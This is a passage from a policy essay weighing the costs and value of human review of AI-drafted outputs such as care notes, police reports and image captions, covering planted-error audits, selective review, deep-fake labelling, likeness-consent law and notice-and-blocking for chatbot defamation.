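Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In almost all of them, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's answer, which is close to what a reviewer does. They compared performance using Hedges' g:

g = (average performance of the team − average performance of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

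The human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). On average, an organisation that cared only about performance would have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

Splitting that average by whether people or the AI did better alone is more useful for deciding where to require review. When people did better, the team beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54).

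In one of the experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. The people judging hotel reviews did little better than chance, so they had no good way to tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

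These experiments predate today's models, and about 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options. For tasks that involved creating text, images or other content, the teams' average effect was slightly positive (g = 0.19) but not reliably different from zero. Since 2023, AI has overtaken people at many more tasks, so reviewers who have no information the software lacks are now more likely to make its outputs worse.

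Helen's caseworker saw things that the software can't get from an audio recording, such as Helen's empty fridge and the way Helen held on to the furniture when she walked. On those matters the caseworker is like the people who were good at identifying birds, however capable the model becomes. A clerk in another building who has only the draft is more like the people judging hotel reviews.

### Checking AI-written notes

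The studies closest to Helen's note come from medicine. *For the record* (2026), a review of AI tools that draft clinical notes, contains the strongest single result in favor of human review. In notes produced by speech recognition, human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Speech recognition tends to produce wrong words, which often look out of place. Omissions from a summary are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks odd. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026) concludes that missing information is still the main weakness of AI note summaries and is harder to detect than a hallucination. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* (2026) reports on a 2025 trial in which a breast surgery team scored AI summaries of 62 patients' charts.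 The team gave 84% of the summaries high marks for accuracy but marked 45% down for omitting relevant information.

Summaries can also change how certain a statement is. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (2026) gives the example of a patient who says "I think this is anxiety" and whose symptoms are summarized as "caused by anxiety". If Helen says she once wondered whether she had taken her tablets twice, the note might read "confused about her medication". A caseworker who only roughly remembers the conversation could easily accept that wording, because the note is about the right subject.

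Even experts may disagree about whether a summary is good. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (2026), fifteen surgeons rated AI summaries of heart patients' hospital stays. Their agreement was only moderate, and the estimate for completeness was so uncertain that the true agreement could have been poor. If reviewers can't agree on what a complete note contains, a rule requiring complete notes will produce different results depending on the reviewer.

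In most of these studies, clinicians rated summaries. Their ratings show how good the summaries were, but not how many errors the same clinicians would catch during routine work, when nobody had asked them to look for any. The interviews with British social workers, whose checks took anything from minutes to hours, don't show how many errors reviewers catch either. To test premise 3 properly for care notes, researchers would have to put known errors into drafts, give them to working caseworkers, and count how many reached the file, which none of the studies above did.

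### What improves checking

The strongest evidence supports having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the machine's. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces with labels that were right, wrong or "unresolved". People were generally more accurate when the label gave no answer than when it gave a wrong one. Green, who is sceptical of most proposals for improving oversight, accepts that asking people for a preliminary decision can help.

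Before opening the draft, a caseworker could spend a minute listing the five or six most important things she learned about Helen. If "dizzy spells" is on her list but not in the draft, she will notice the omission. If she wrote a whole note first, she would gain nothing from the software. Listing first is a reasonable extension of the face-matching results, but it needs its own trial. It would also change some professionals' habits. In a survey before the breast surgery trial, half of the surgeons said they read an assistant's summary before the patient's chart, and the other half said they varied the order.

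Reviewers need access to the source to catch some errors. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025) describes an AI summary which stated that a doctor had raised a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse. A clinician who reviewed the full record found that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient was tolerating it well, and that the blood test hadn't been done yet. Nobody could have discovered this from the summary alone, because it was plausible.

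Links from each sentence to its source make such checks quicker but don't help with omissions, since a missing sentence has no link. The breast surgery team rated the summaries' citations highly but still found many of the summaries incomplete. These studies also didn't compare reviewers who had the source with reviewers who lacked it, so they don't show how many more errors reviewers catch when they have it.

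Planting errors would make up for the rarity of real ones. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into passport officers' lists to measure how many they find. Suppose one draft care note in 500 contains a serious falsehood and a caseworker checks 250 drafts a year. She would see a real one about every two years, too seldom to keep her alert or to show how well she catches them. If the council planted a false sentence in one draft in 50, she would see five a year.

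Five planted errors are too few to judge one caseworker fairly, but 20 caseworkers would see 100 between them. If they caught 80, the council could be fairly confident that its caseworkers catch between 72% and 88% of errors of that type. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, unlike the spy squirrels in Draft One, and before the note was filed, the software would have to remove any that the caseworker missed. There is good reason to expect planted errors to measure checking well, but it is less certain that they also improve it, and the experiments described here didn't test whether they do.

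Giving reviewers fewer items should help too. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports that people rely on the software more when they are hurried. Difficulty also matters. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that software swayed people more when masks made the faces harder to compare. Reviewers are therefore most likely to defer on the items where an independent opinion would be most valuable. In a simulation in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, while a clerk with 400 items an hour has nine seconds for each. But more time alone isn't enough, since Howard's volunteers could take as long as they liked and the labels still influenced them.

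Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. White and colleagues cite experiments in which feedback made people more accurate at matching faces. The passport officers rarely learned whether they had been right, which may explain why years of practice didn't help them. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also complained about a lack of feedback. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), EU Policy Lab's summary of that study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Planted errors would supply some of that data, because the council knows the right answer in advance.

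Choosing the right reviewers may matter as much as training them. Individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85% on White's test. Such differences tend to persist, so an agency could gain a lot by testing people before giving them the job.

Prejudice that a reviewer shares with the software is harder to remedy. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people link a racial group with high or low status. Those who took it were up to 13% more likely to choose people who defied the stereotype for a job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Helen's caseworker could catch every planted falsehood for a year and still approve milder words for women's needs than for men's.

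## What review costs at scale

A reviewer who catches only half of the errors can still be worth paying if each error does enough damage. Review pays when

p × d × H > c

Here p is the chance that an output contains a harmful error, d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, H is the average harm from one error, and c is the cost of a check, including any delay. The left side is the harm an average check prevents.

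Suppose 2% of outputs contain a harmful error, reviewers catch half of them, and each check costs $1 (two minutes of work at $30 an hour). Review is then worth its cost if the average error would cause more than $100 of harm. That threshold rises to $500 if reviewers catch only 10% of the errors, and to $2,500 if they catch 2%. Low catch rates are realistic. The Federation of American Scientists describes an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced police officers corrected reports that contained planted errors. They missed many, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife, but they had not been trained to edit AI-written text.

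For the large county with 50,000 care notes a year, a ten-minute check would cost $5 per note, or $250,000 a year. If one note in 500 is seriously false and caseworkers catch half of those, the county stops 50 false notes at $5,000 each. That seems a fair price for keeping an invented suicide risk out of Helen's file. With a better model that made serious errors in one note in 5,000, each false note stopped would cost $50,000.

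Reviewers can also add errors. If a is the chance that a reviewer adds an equally harmful error, the test becomes (p × d − a) × H > c. In the first example, setting a to 0.5% doubles the harm an error must cause to justify review, to $200. At 1%, reviewers add as many errors as they remove, so review isn't worth its cost however harmful the errors are.

H is the hardest number to estimate. The car that Sergio Ramirez couldn't buy had a price, but there is no market price for the harm of being called a terrorist in front of a salesman. Some trivial errors also do a surprising amount of harm. Prosecutors in King County described an otherwise excellent AI-assisted report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The Federation of American Scientists points out that defence lawyers could raise such an error for years, whenever the officer who signed the report testifies.

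The test also adds up costs and harms that fall on different people. The council pays for the check on Helen's note, but Helen bears most of the harm if the note is wrong. A council that counts only its own expenses will therefore check too little, as will a search company that counts only the lawsuits it expects to lose.

### A platform and a museum

In a 2021 paper, Hanley and colleagues cite historical figures of 350 million images uploaded to Facebook each day, compared with 2,500 pieces in the entire collection of the Museum of Contemporary Art Chicago. The table assumes that a person spends two minutes on each image.

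| | Images | Hours of checking | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, every image | 350 million a day | 11.7 million a day | 1.46 million on eight-hour shifts |
| Facebook, 1% of images | 3.5 million a day | 117,000 a day | 14,600 on eight-hour shifts |
| The museum's whole collection | 2,500 in all | 83 in all | One person for about two weeks |

At $30 an hour, checking every Facebook image would cost $350 million a day, or about $128 billion a year. Even at nine seconds an image, the pace of the clerk who approves 400 items an hour, Facebook would need about 109,000 reviewers, and they would miss most of what matters.

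The museum can finish describing a new piece before putting it online, whereas Facebook describes an image as soon as someone uploads it. If Facebook had enough reviewers for 340 million of the 350 million images uploaded each day, the backlog would grow by 10 million a day and reach 300 million after a month.

Reviewing most of those images would not be worth the expense anyway. A wrong description of someone's lunch does far less than $100 of harm, so the platform has to choose which images human reviewers check.

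### Sending only some outputs to people

In selective review, people check the outputs that seem most likely to be wrong or most harmful if wrong. An organisation can choose these by category, such as every sentence that accuses someone of a crime, or choose the outputs to which the software assigns the lowest confidence.

Reviewing only the captions most likely to be wrong makes each check much more productive. Suppose 2% of a platform's captions are harmfully wrong, and the 1% with the lowest model confidence contain a fifth of all the errors. Then 40% of the captions that reach a reviewer are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the errors they see and each check costs $1, review is worth the cost when the average harm from an error exceeds $5, compared with $100 if captions were chosen at random. But reviewers see only a fifth of the errors and catch half of those, so 90% of the wrong captions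 stay online.

Helen's photograph shows how using confidence scores to choose which labels to review can fail. The classifier gave "nurse" a score of 0.83 and "doctor" a score of 0.41. If the hospital sent only labels scoring below 0.8 to a person, the reviewer would see "doctor", which is correct, while the incorrect label "nurse" would go onto the page unreviewed.

This is predictable from how classifiers learn. A high score means that the photograph resembles the training pictures that carried the label. If most women photographed in hospitals were labelled as nurses in the training data, the software will give that mistake a high score, so errors that come from stereotypes are among the least likely to reach a reviewer. A high score also doesn't show whether a detail such as a wheelchair belongs in the description.

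Selecting notes by category avoids part of this problem. If a council sends every note that mentions suicide to a second person, the invented suicidal thoughts will reach that person however fluent the sentence is. A police department could do the same with every apparent confession, including the claim that Daniel Price "acknowledged pushing his neighbour". However, the software can only search for words that are in a note, and a note that leaves out Helen's dizzy spells contains no word that would trigger a check.

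An organisation that reviews only selected outputs can't tell from them how many errors it is missing. To estimate that, someone has to check a random sample of the rest.

### Does drafting save the time that checking takes?

Suppliers of drafting tools can argue that if software writes a report in seconds, the time saved could make up for the time spent checking it. To test this, researchers have to time the drafting and the checking together.

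In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) timed report writing by police in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. They measured the time from when an officer opened a report to when the officer submitted it to a supervisor, which included drafting, correcting and all the other paperwork. Across 755 reports, the tool made no significant difference to the time taken. A comparison of more than 6,000 reports over a full year gave the same result.

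The main estimate was very imprecise because a few reports stayed open for a very long time. An analysis that reduces their influence is more informative. Its margin of error ranges from about 20% less time per report to about 20% more. A modest saving is still possible, but the 82% saving that Axon advertised is not, at least in Manchester.

In Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, Matthew Barter, a Manchester police lieutenant and one of the researchers, gave two likely reasons why the tool didn't save more time. Officers had to verify and correct the drafts, and they still had to enter data the tool couldn't handle, such as separate records for each witness and each piece of property. Adams and colleagues add that many officers already used templates for common offences. The researchers did not time these activities separately, so the trial can't show how much of any time saved was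 then spent on checking.

In Just Science's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams says about half of the officers who used the tool believed it had saved them time. According to Barter, the work felt faster because it took less thought. Staff estimates are therefore weak evidence, but they make up much of the evidence for large savings. Adams suspected that the 82% was also a staff estimate. Axon told Proof News that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes each, and said its figures came from the experience of many agencies. KQED reports that police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it.

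Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried an AI report-writing tool for three months and decided not to continue. The tool did not produce the significant savings they had hoped for, according to Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (2024).

In *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) studied a tool that Hertfordshire police used to draft statements from video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. The tool produced a first draft in two or three minutes, but overall it added an expected 18.5 minutes of work to each incident, or 43 to 67 minutes to a shift.

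Checking took so long because officers couldn't dismiss some of the software's errors at a glance. One draft claimed that a man had "a known history of violence", which the witness had not said. Another described clear weather and a quiet residential street that nobody had mentioned. In a third case, the software wrote that a man had taken the victim's phone and ended her emergency call, but in the officer's own version the man had knocked it out of her hand. If a case went to court, the force also had to disclose earlier versions of the documents, so someone had at least three more documents to redact and supply on request.

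This was the first version of the tool, many of its users worked with it only briefly, and the force did not assign it at random. Longer interviews may also have reflected more careful questioning. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird supported testing the second version.

Results from medicine are better. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial of 238 doctors, found that one AI note-taking tool cut the time doctors spent in their notes by 9.5%, while another made no significant difference. Doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits, so the effect on those visits may have been larger. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a study of more than 1,800 clinicians who used such tools and 6,770 who didn't, across five American hospital systems. The users spent 16 minutes less a day on documentation,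 a drop of 10%, but no less time on records outside working hours. The clinicians chose whether to use the tools, so this is weaker evidence than the trial.

The time saved on writing can look much larger than the time saved on the whole job. In simulated appointments with family doctors, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation fell from 36% of the appointment to 11%, but appointments were not significantly shorter once reviewing and editing were included. The most encouraging result comes from emergency medicine, where *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* linked AI scribes to 73 fewer seconds of documentation per patient, a 28% reduction.

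All these studies measured the checking people chose to do, and none required a doctor or officer to compare the whole draft with the recording. In the randomised trial, doctors said they occasionally noticed clinically significant inaccuracies, so a stricter check might well have found more. It would also have taken longer, and two ten-minute checks would take more than the 16 minutes saved each day.

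Most of the tools date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models probably need fewer corrections. But if caseworkers must listen to the relevant parts of a recording before they sign, listening will take just as long even when the draft is perfect.

Some official estimates of time savings leave out checking. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) reports that British probation staff used an AI tool to summarise more than 1.2 million meetings in under ten months. The ministry estimates that this saved 200,000 hours, based on ten minutes per meeting, which it makes clear is an assumption rather than a measurement. If each summary needed ten minutes of checking that the assumption didn't allow for, there would be no time saving.

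Time measurements also don't capture the later effects of reviewing a draft instead of writing one. Adams argues that officers think through an event by writing about it, and that they will remember less of it if they only review a draft. Another guest on the same podcast, former deputy police chief Christian Quinn, imagines an officer in court who can say only that the AI wrote the report and he signed it. Adams suggests that officers begin with their own notes or dictation, let the software shape them, and then edit every sentence. This would use up some of the time saved, but it could make the officers better reviewers.

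### When the output never appears

So far the comparison has been between checked and unchecked outputs, but under a review requirement, an organisation that can't afford the checks may publish nothing. In the table below, the value of an output to the people who use it (V) is $3, 2% of outputs are harmfully wrong, reviewers catch and correct half of those, and a check costs $1.

| What the organisation does | Expected net value | If an error does $120 of harm | If an error does $10,000 of harm |
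|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes without a check | V − p × H | $0.60 | −$197 |
| Checks, then publishes | V − p × (1 − d) × H − c | $0.80 | −$98 |
| Publishes nothing | 0 | $0 | $0 |

When the harm is $120, checking captions is best, but publishing them unchecked is still much better than publishing none. A rule that forbids unchecked captions would therefore improve matters at a hospital that can pay a reviewer but make them worse at one that can't. When the harm is $10,000, a check is clearly worth the $1 it costs, but publishing nothing is still best because reviewers miss half of the errors.

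Facebook's project lead said something similar about automatic descriptions: "in some cases, no data is better than bad data". That is right for a label like "gorilla", but for most photographs a blind reader loses more from no description than from one with a small mistake.

Late records can be just as harmful. If an assessment waits three weeks for a reviewer, Helen may spend those weeks without help in the bath. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* reports that 20 staff in children's services submitted assessments and reports 65% faster with a drafting tool. Practitioners also estimated they saved around 11 hours a week, and business support staff five. These figures deserve the same caution as other staff estimates. But even if a tool saves no working time, getting a report in sooner helps the family waiting for it.

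People with little money often have to choose between an unchecked record and none. In England and Wales, contractors produce the transcripts of Crown Court cases, and some victims of crime have had to pay thousands of pounds for one, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain to test AI for court transcripts*. The courts service is now testing whether AI can meet the required accuracy standards at lower cost, as Local Government Lawyer's *HMCTS to pilot AI transcription service for court records* reports. For a victim who wants to know what the judge said about her, a free transcript with a few errors may be far better than an accurate one she can't afford, but a court that relies on the transcript to decide an appeal needs an accurate one.

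Workers can also be worse off. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* describes an evaluation in three English councils in which a neurodivergent practitioner and a non-native English speaker praised the tool, while other staff complained that edits were sometimes time-consuming. In Hertfordshire, officers with dyslexia were more enthusiastic than experienced writers, who spent longer correcting the drafts.

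If poor people always get the unchecked version because it is better than nothing, councils and courts have little reason to offer them anything better. Someone who can pay for a private care adviser will have notes that a person has read, while Helen's may go unread for years. Being better than nothing justifies an unchecked record only when the organisation can show that it can't provide a checked one.

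### Who pays

Large organisations can spread the cost of setting up a review system over many outputs. Testing a drafting tool properly costs about the same for 24 officers as for 2,400, so it costs about a hundred times as much per officer in the smaller department. About three quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and few of them employ anyone who could run the test.

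The 24-officer police department in Grover Beach, California, tried Draft One free for 90 days and then decided that $65 per officer per month was too expensive, New Times reports. One officer thought it saved him five to ten minutes on a report that took two or three hours. If an officer's time costs $50 an hour, he would need to save 78 minutes a month to cover the fee, which would take eight to 16 reports. That is achievable on paper, but the department saves no cash unless it can employ fewer people, and a department this small can't cut a fraction of an officer.

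Other departments see a choice between software and staff. In Pima County, Arizona, the sheriff's deputies' union helped defeat a proposed $45 million, ten-year AI contract, partly because it feared the contract would use up money for hiring and keeping officers. A department that buys such a package and employs fewer people has fewer officers with time for careful review.

Small publishers have the same difficulty. If a local newspaper runs thirty AI-assisted articles a day and each takes an hour to check, it needs almost four full-time editors just to check them. If it checks only the three that accuse somebody of something, such as one claiming that Helen lost her medical licence, and spends two hours on each, one editor can finish in six hours.

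Managers can also reduce the cost of review by setting quotas, which shifts the burden to reviewers and the people described. At $30 an hour, a nine-second check costs 7.5 cents. Suppose it catches 5% of harmful errors, while the two-minute check catches 50%. If 2% of outputs contain such errors, the nine-second check covers its cost once the average harm exceeds $75, and the two-minute check does so above $100. But if an error does $1,000 of harm, the net gain per output is 93 cents for the short check and $9 for the longer one. Managers should therefore compare the net gains, because a check can cover its cost and still miss 95% of harmful errors.

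Parker argues that social workers should keep the time that transcription tools save so that they can review the results. Most of the social workers in her institute's study could still decide how to use that time, but one team leader expected that targets might change this by bringing larger caseloads or quicker appointments. If Helen's council fills the saved half-hour with another visit, her caseworker will have more notes to approve and less time to check them.

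## Alternatives to checking every output

If Helen's council can't give her caseworker time to compare notes with recordings, it may look for a less time-consuming measure that protects Helen just as well. The fourth premise of the argument from error is that no such measure exists. Comparing birth dates would have been such a measure for TransUnion's terrorist alerts. For other outputs, there are at least seven possible measures, which address different faults.

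| Measure | What it mainly prevents | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the output | Stereotypes and unwanted identity categories | Readers, who have to manage without it |
| Labelling it as AI-made | Mistaking a synthetic video for a recording | The publisher, and then the viewer, who has to decide what to believe |
| Asking the subject's consent | Unwanted use of a face or voice | Whoever wants to use the likeness |
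| Letting subjects describe themselves | Unwanted identity categories | The subject |
| Correcting after notice | Repetition of a known error | The subject, and then the company |
| Auditing samples | Patterns across many outputs | Auditors |
| Checking by a second AI system | Statements that the source doesn't support | Software, and whoever handles its warnings |

### Withholding, and Wikipedia's bans

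An organisation can avoid describing people badly by leaving some details out. Google did this when it stopped tagging people as "man" or "woman", and the hospital could do the same with professions. Helen's blind former colleague would no longer hear that she was a nurse, but he wouldn't hear that she was a doctor either.

Wikipedia withholds much more. Three community discussions in 2025 led the English-language edition to prohibit most AI-generated images. Its page on AI image use quotes a "clear consensus" against using them to depict living people. Editors can still discuss marginal cases, such as a photograph that AI has heavily enhanced or a well-known AI image of someone. The German edition never accepts an AI image in place of a missing portrait, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*. A Wikipedia article about Helen would therefore have no picture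 of her if no photograph were available, even if everyone who knew her thought an AI portrait was a perfect likeness.

In November 2025, English Wikipedia editors were not supposed to create articles with language models and were expected to review any other AI-written text they added, according to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*. On 20 March 2026, the volunteers adopted a stricter guideline, which prohibits using large language models to generate or rewrite article content, even if the editor checks every word. Editors may still accept a model's suggestions for polishing their own writing if they review them and the model adds no content. Translations from other editions have separate rules.

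404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that "editors were being overwhelmed" by problems with language models. Review requirements easily fail when the person responsible for checking the text can skip it without consequence. A contributor can generate an article in a minute, and if she doesn't check it, other volunteers have to.

Wikipedia editors still have to check text despite the ban. Under the guideline, they need more than stylistic signs before they punish anyone, because some people naturally write like a language model. They have to check whether the text follows Wikipedia's content policies, which usually means opening its sources.

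The loss from a ban depends on what the software was contributing. Police in Manchester, New Hampshire, saved no measurable time with Draft One, so a department like theirs would lose little by having officers write their own reports again. A museum that deleted 68,000 image descriptions could not replace them for years.

### Labels on deep fakes

Since August 2026, the AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake to disclose that the content is artificial. The duty covers images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful to someone. The European Commission reads "existing" to include realistic people who don't exist but could. The duty applies even if the maker doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If older people or children are likely to see a video, the duty can apply because they would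 be fooled, even if other viewers wouldn't be.

A publisher that reviews an AI-written text does not have to label it, but the duty to label deep fakes has no such exception. This difference makes sense because an editor who checks an AI-written article can establish that its claims are true, and readers then lose little by not knowing how it was written. Checking the video of Helen cannot make it a recording of something she did. The same is true of one of the Commission's examples of a deep fake, an avatar of a company's chief executive congratulating the staff on the year's results. The chief executive never gave that speech, although they presumably approved every word and the results may be accurate.

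People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools. Companies that supply AI generators must also embed a machine-readable mark in what their systems produce, but the publisher can't rely on that mark, because ordinary viewers won't notice it. A photograph with minor edits such as colour correction usually isn't a deep fake, and neither is an AI-generated cartoon of a historical event.

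Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional have a lighter disclosure duty. A film with a digitally de-aged actor needs some disclosure, but not one that spoils the film. If a work is both creative and informative, the ordinary duty applies. Satirists must still respect the data protection and other rights of the people they imitate.

If the company selling the joint-pain pill itself made the video of Helen, it would have to label the video, even if it was based outside the EU, as long as it foresaw that people there would watch it. If the company only commissioned an advertising agency and had no say in how the agency used AI, the agency would have to label the video instead. A neighbour who made the video as a private joke would not have to label it. The platform hosting the video would not have to either, although the Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve the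 marks.

Someone willing to fake a doctor's endorsement is unlikely to label it as AI-generated. Even an honest label wouldn't solve Helen's problem, because viewers who read "made with AI" might reasonably assume that she had licensed her face to the company, as some people do. Since 2025, users have also used Grok, the chatbot on X, to alter photographs of real people without their consent to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Most of these requests targeted women and girls. Accurately labeling those pictures would do almost nothing for the people in them.

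### Consent to a synthetic likeness

These cases lack permission, which only the person depicted can give. A reviewer at the pill company can check whether Helen signed a contract. If she didn't, the reviewer can stop the video but can't approve it on her behalf.

Privacy and publicity rights in American states cover some uses of a person's likeness. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2024), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that these rights were not enough and proposed a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas, meaning imitations that are hard to tell from the real thing. The law would protect everyone for at least their lifetime, whether or not they were famous or their likeness had commercial value.

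Under the proposal, making a replica would not be illegal by itself, but distributing one could be, even for non-commercial purposes. Distributors would be liable only if they actually knew that it was a replica of a particular person and that the person had not authorised it. People could license their replicas but not sell the rights outright, so a 19-year-old singer couldn't permanently sign away her voice. The office also recommended fixed damages or payment of the winner's legal fees, because otherwise only rich people could afford to sue.

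The knowledge requirement protects a local television station that broadcasts the video of Helen believing it is real. But she may have to tell each distributor that the video is fake before that distributor can be liable. Online platforms would be protected if they removed a replica after receiving an effective notice. Although consent is supposed to come first, Helen would often be objecting after the video had been distributed.

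The NO FAKES Act would put a similar right into law. It would give every individual a new intellectual property right and make anyone who produces or distributes an unauthorised replica liable (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved an amended version on 18 June 2026.

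The bill then stalled on 30 September, when Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Cruz and the bill's sponsor, fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn, have long disagreed over how to regulate AI. A single senator can block a bill when its sponsor tries to pass it by unanimous consent, so the objection doesn't show how a full vote would go.

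The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, oppose the bill. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* quotes NetChoice's Amy Bos, who argued that it creates a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content. Penalties run up to $750,000, according to the same summary. Suppose a politician complains about a parody that uses a copy of his voice. If the platform wrongly leaves it up, it could face a large penalty, but if it takes the parody down, it loses only a few views. Most platforms would take it down, so people could use complaints to remove videos they simply disliked.

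For a law on AI-generated replicas of people, the Copyright Office preferred a balancing test to a list of exempt categories, because a list might exempt too much or too little. A judge with evidence and several months can weigh the value of a parody against the harm to its target, but a moderator with a queue of notices can't do that reliably and would find a flat exemption for parody much easier to apply. However, a flat exemption would tempt a company selling pills to add a joke to its advertisement so that it counted as parody. Fake endorsements and sexual images are much easier to judge than political satire, so a narrower law that covered only those would give platforms fewer reasons to remove lawful speech.

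Even real consent may not cover every use of a person's likeness. The fashion model Francheska Pujols licensed some photographs and videos of herself to the retailer Rainbow. Loeb & Loeb's *When Does an AI Alteration Become a New Depiction* (2026) describes her lawsuit, which alleges that Rainbow used AI to show her in poses, clothes and settings she had never been photographed in or authorised. Someone at Rainbow could have studied each image closely and found nothing wrong with it, so the useful check would have been to compare the image with the licence. As reported, the NO FAKES Act would limit digital replica licences to ten years, which would give people a chance to reconsider but wouldn't settle what each licence covers.

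Consent is also the wrong requirement for most factual claims. If a surgeon has lost his licence, a newspaper shouldn't need his permission to report it. A police officer can't ask Daniel Price to approve the neighbour's accusation before writing it down.

### Letting people describe themselves

People usually know best how to describe their own identity. If Helen writes "retired doctor" on a profile that the hospital's captioning software can read, nobody has to guess from her clothes. She can also leave out "disabled", in which case the software should too. Using her own description is cheaper than having a stranger review the caption and more likely to produce words she accepts.

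With self-descriptions, the person described has to do most of the work before she knows which organisations will describe her. People whom software often misdescribes have the most to write and update. A self-description also shouldn't settle a disputed fact, because a man convicted of fraud could then describe himself as an honest businessman.

Publishing an accurate self-description can even help someone impersonate its author, because true details can make false ones more believable. On 23 August 2025 the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, of the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, found his photograph and a correct biography of himself on a website called ArchZine, above articles he had never written. In *An AI slop farm stole my identity* (Kayser-Bril, 2025), he suspects that the site was meant to look like real journalism so that Google News would feature it.

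### Correction after notice

Kayser-Bril found the profile because he starts most workdays by searching for his own name. He emailed the small Bulgarian company that owned ArchZine, but it ignored him. He then asked Bing and Google to remove the articles from their search results. Bing agreed, but Google refused, saying the page was "obviously related" to his current job. It wanted proof that he didn't work there, which seems difficult to provide.

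He also complained to Berlin's data protection authority, which forwarded the complaint to its Bulgarian counterpart. Two months later he had heard nothing more. ArchZine renamed the profile only after specialist lawyers in Paris sent a letter listing the possible prison sentences, and it then gave the profile another stolen identity, this time a lawyer's. The legal fees came to about two weeks' pay at the minimum wage.

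Unlike Helen, Kayser-Bril writes about automated systems for a living, knew which authorities to contact and could pay a lawyer. His case was also simpler than most, because the false articles were on a page he could point to. He writes that any human who looked at the articles would have dismissed them as junk. But requiring publishers to review them would not have helped, because the publisher itself was stealing identities.

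Complaints about chatbots are also harder to resolve because there is no fixed page to correct or take down. In *Large Libel Models*, Eugene Volokh (2023) proposes a solution he calls notice and blocking. Suppose Helen tells an AI company that its chatbot has invented a criminal conviction for her. Once the company knows that the claim is false, it should take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from repeating it, such as filtering its answers. If the company does nothing and the chatbot repeats the claim, Helen could argue that the company is knowingly publishing a falsehood, which would satisfy even the actual malice standard.

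Volokh, a law professor best known for defending free speech, thinks the US Constitution should protect a chatbot's output as much as a newspaper's, but newspapers can still be liable for defamation. In an excerpt from *Large Libel Models* on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he argues that warning users about errors doesn't remove that liability. One reason is that a user who accepts the terms of service can't waive another person's right to sue.

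Under Volokh's proposal, a person would review only the answers people complain about, so a company could afford to have someone spend an hour on each. Judges would also have much less to decide than in a lawsuit over how the company built its model. He accepts that claims about faulty design could be costly, partly because judges and juries without technical training would have to decide which designs were feasible.

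This approach doesn't protect the first person harmed, and it relies on people to find errors about themselves. Blocking can also suppress true statements, as ChatGPT's filter on Brian Hood's name did. A person still has to check whether each complaint is right.

European data protection law goes further in principle, because it requires organisations to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate, even if no one acted with malice. On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025), a digital rights organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint against OpenAI under this requirement on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT described as a murderer.

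According to the complaint, Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was. The story of the murders included his real home town, the correct number of sons and roughly the correct gap between their ages. He was not a public figure and had never been accused of a crime. When he contacted OpenAI, he got a template reply. noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model to produce accurate results about him. noyb also suggested a fine.

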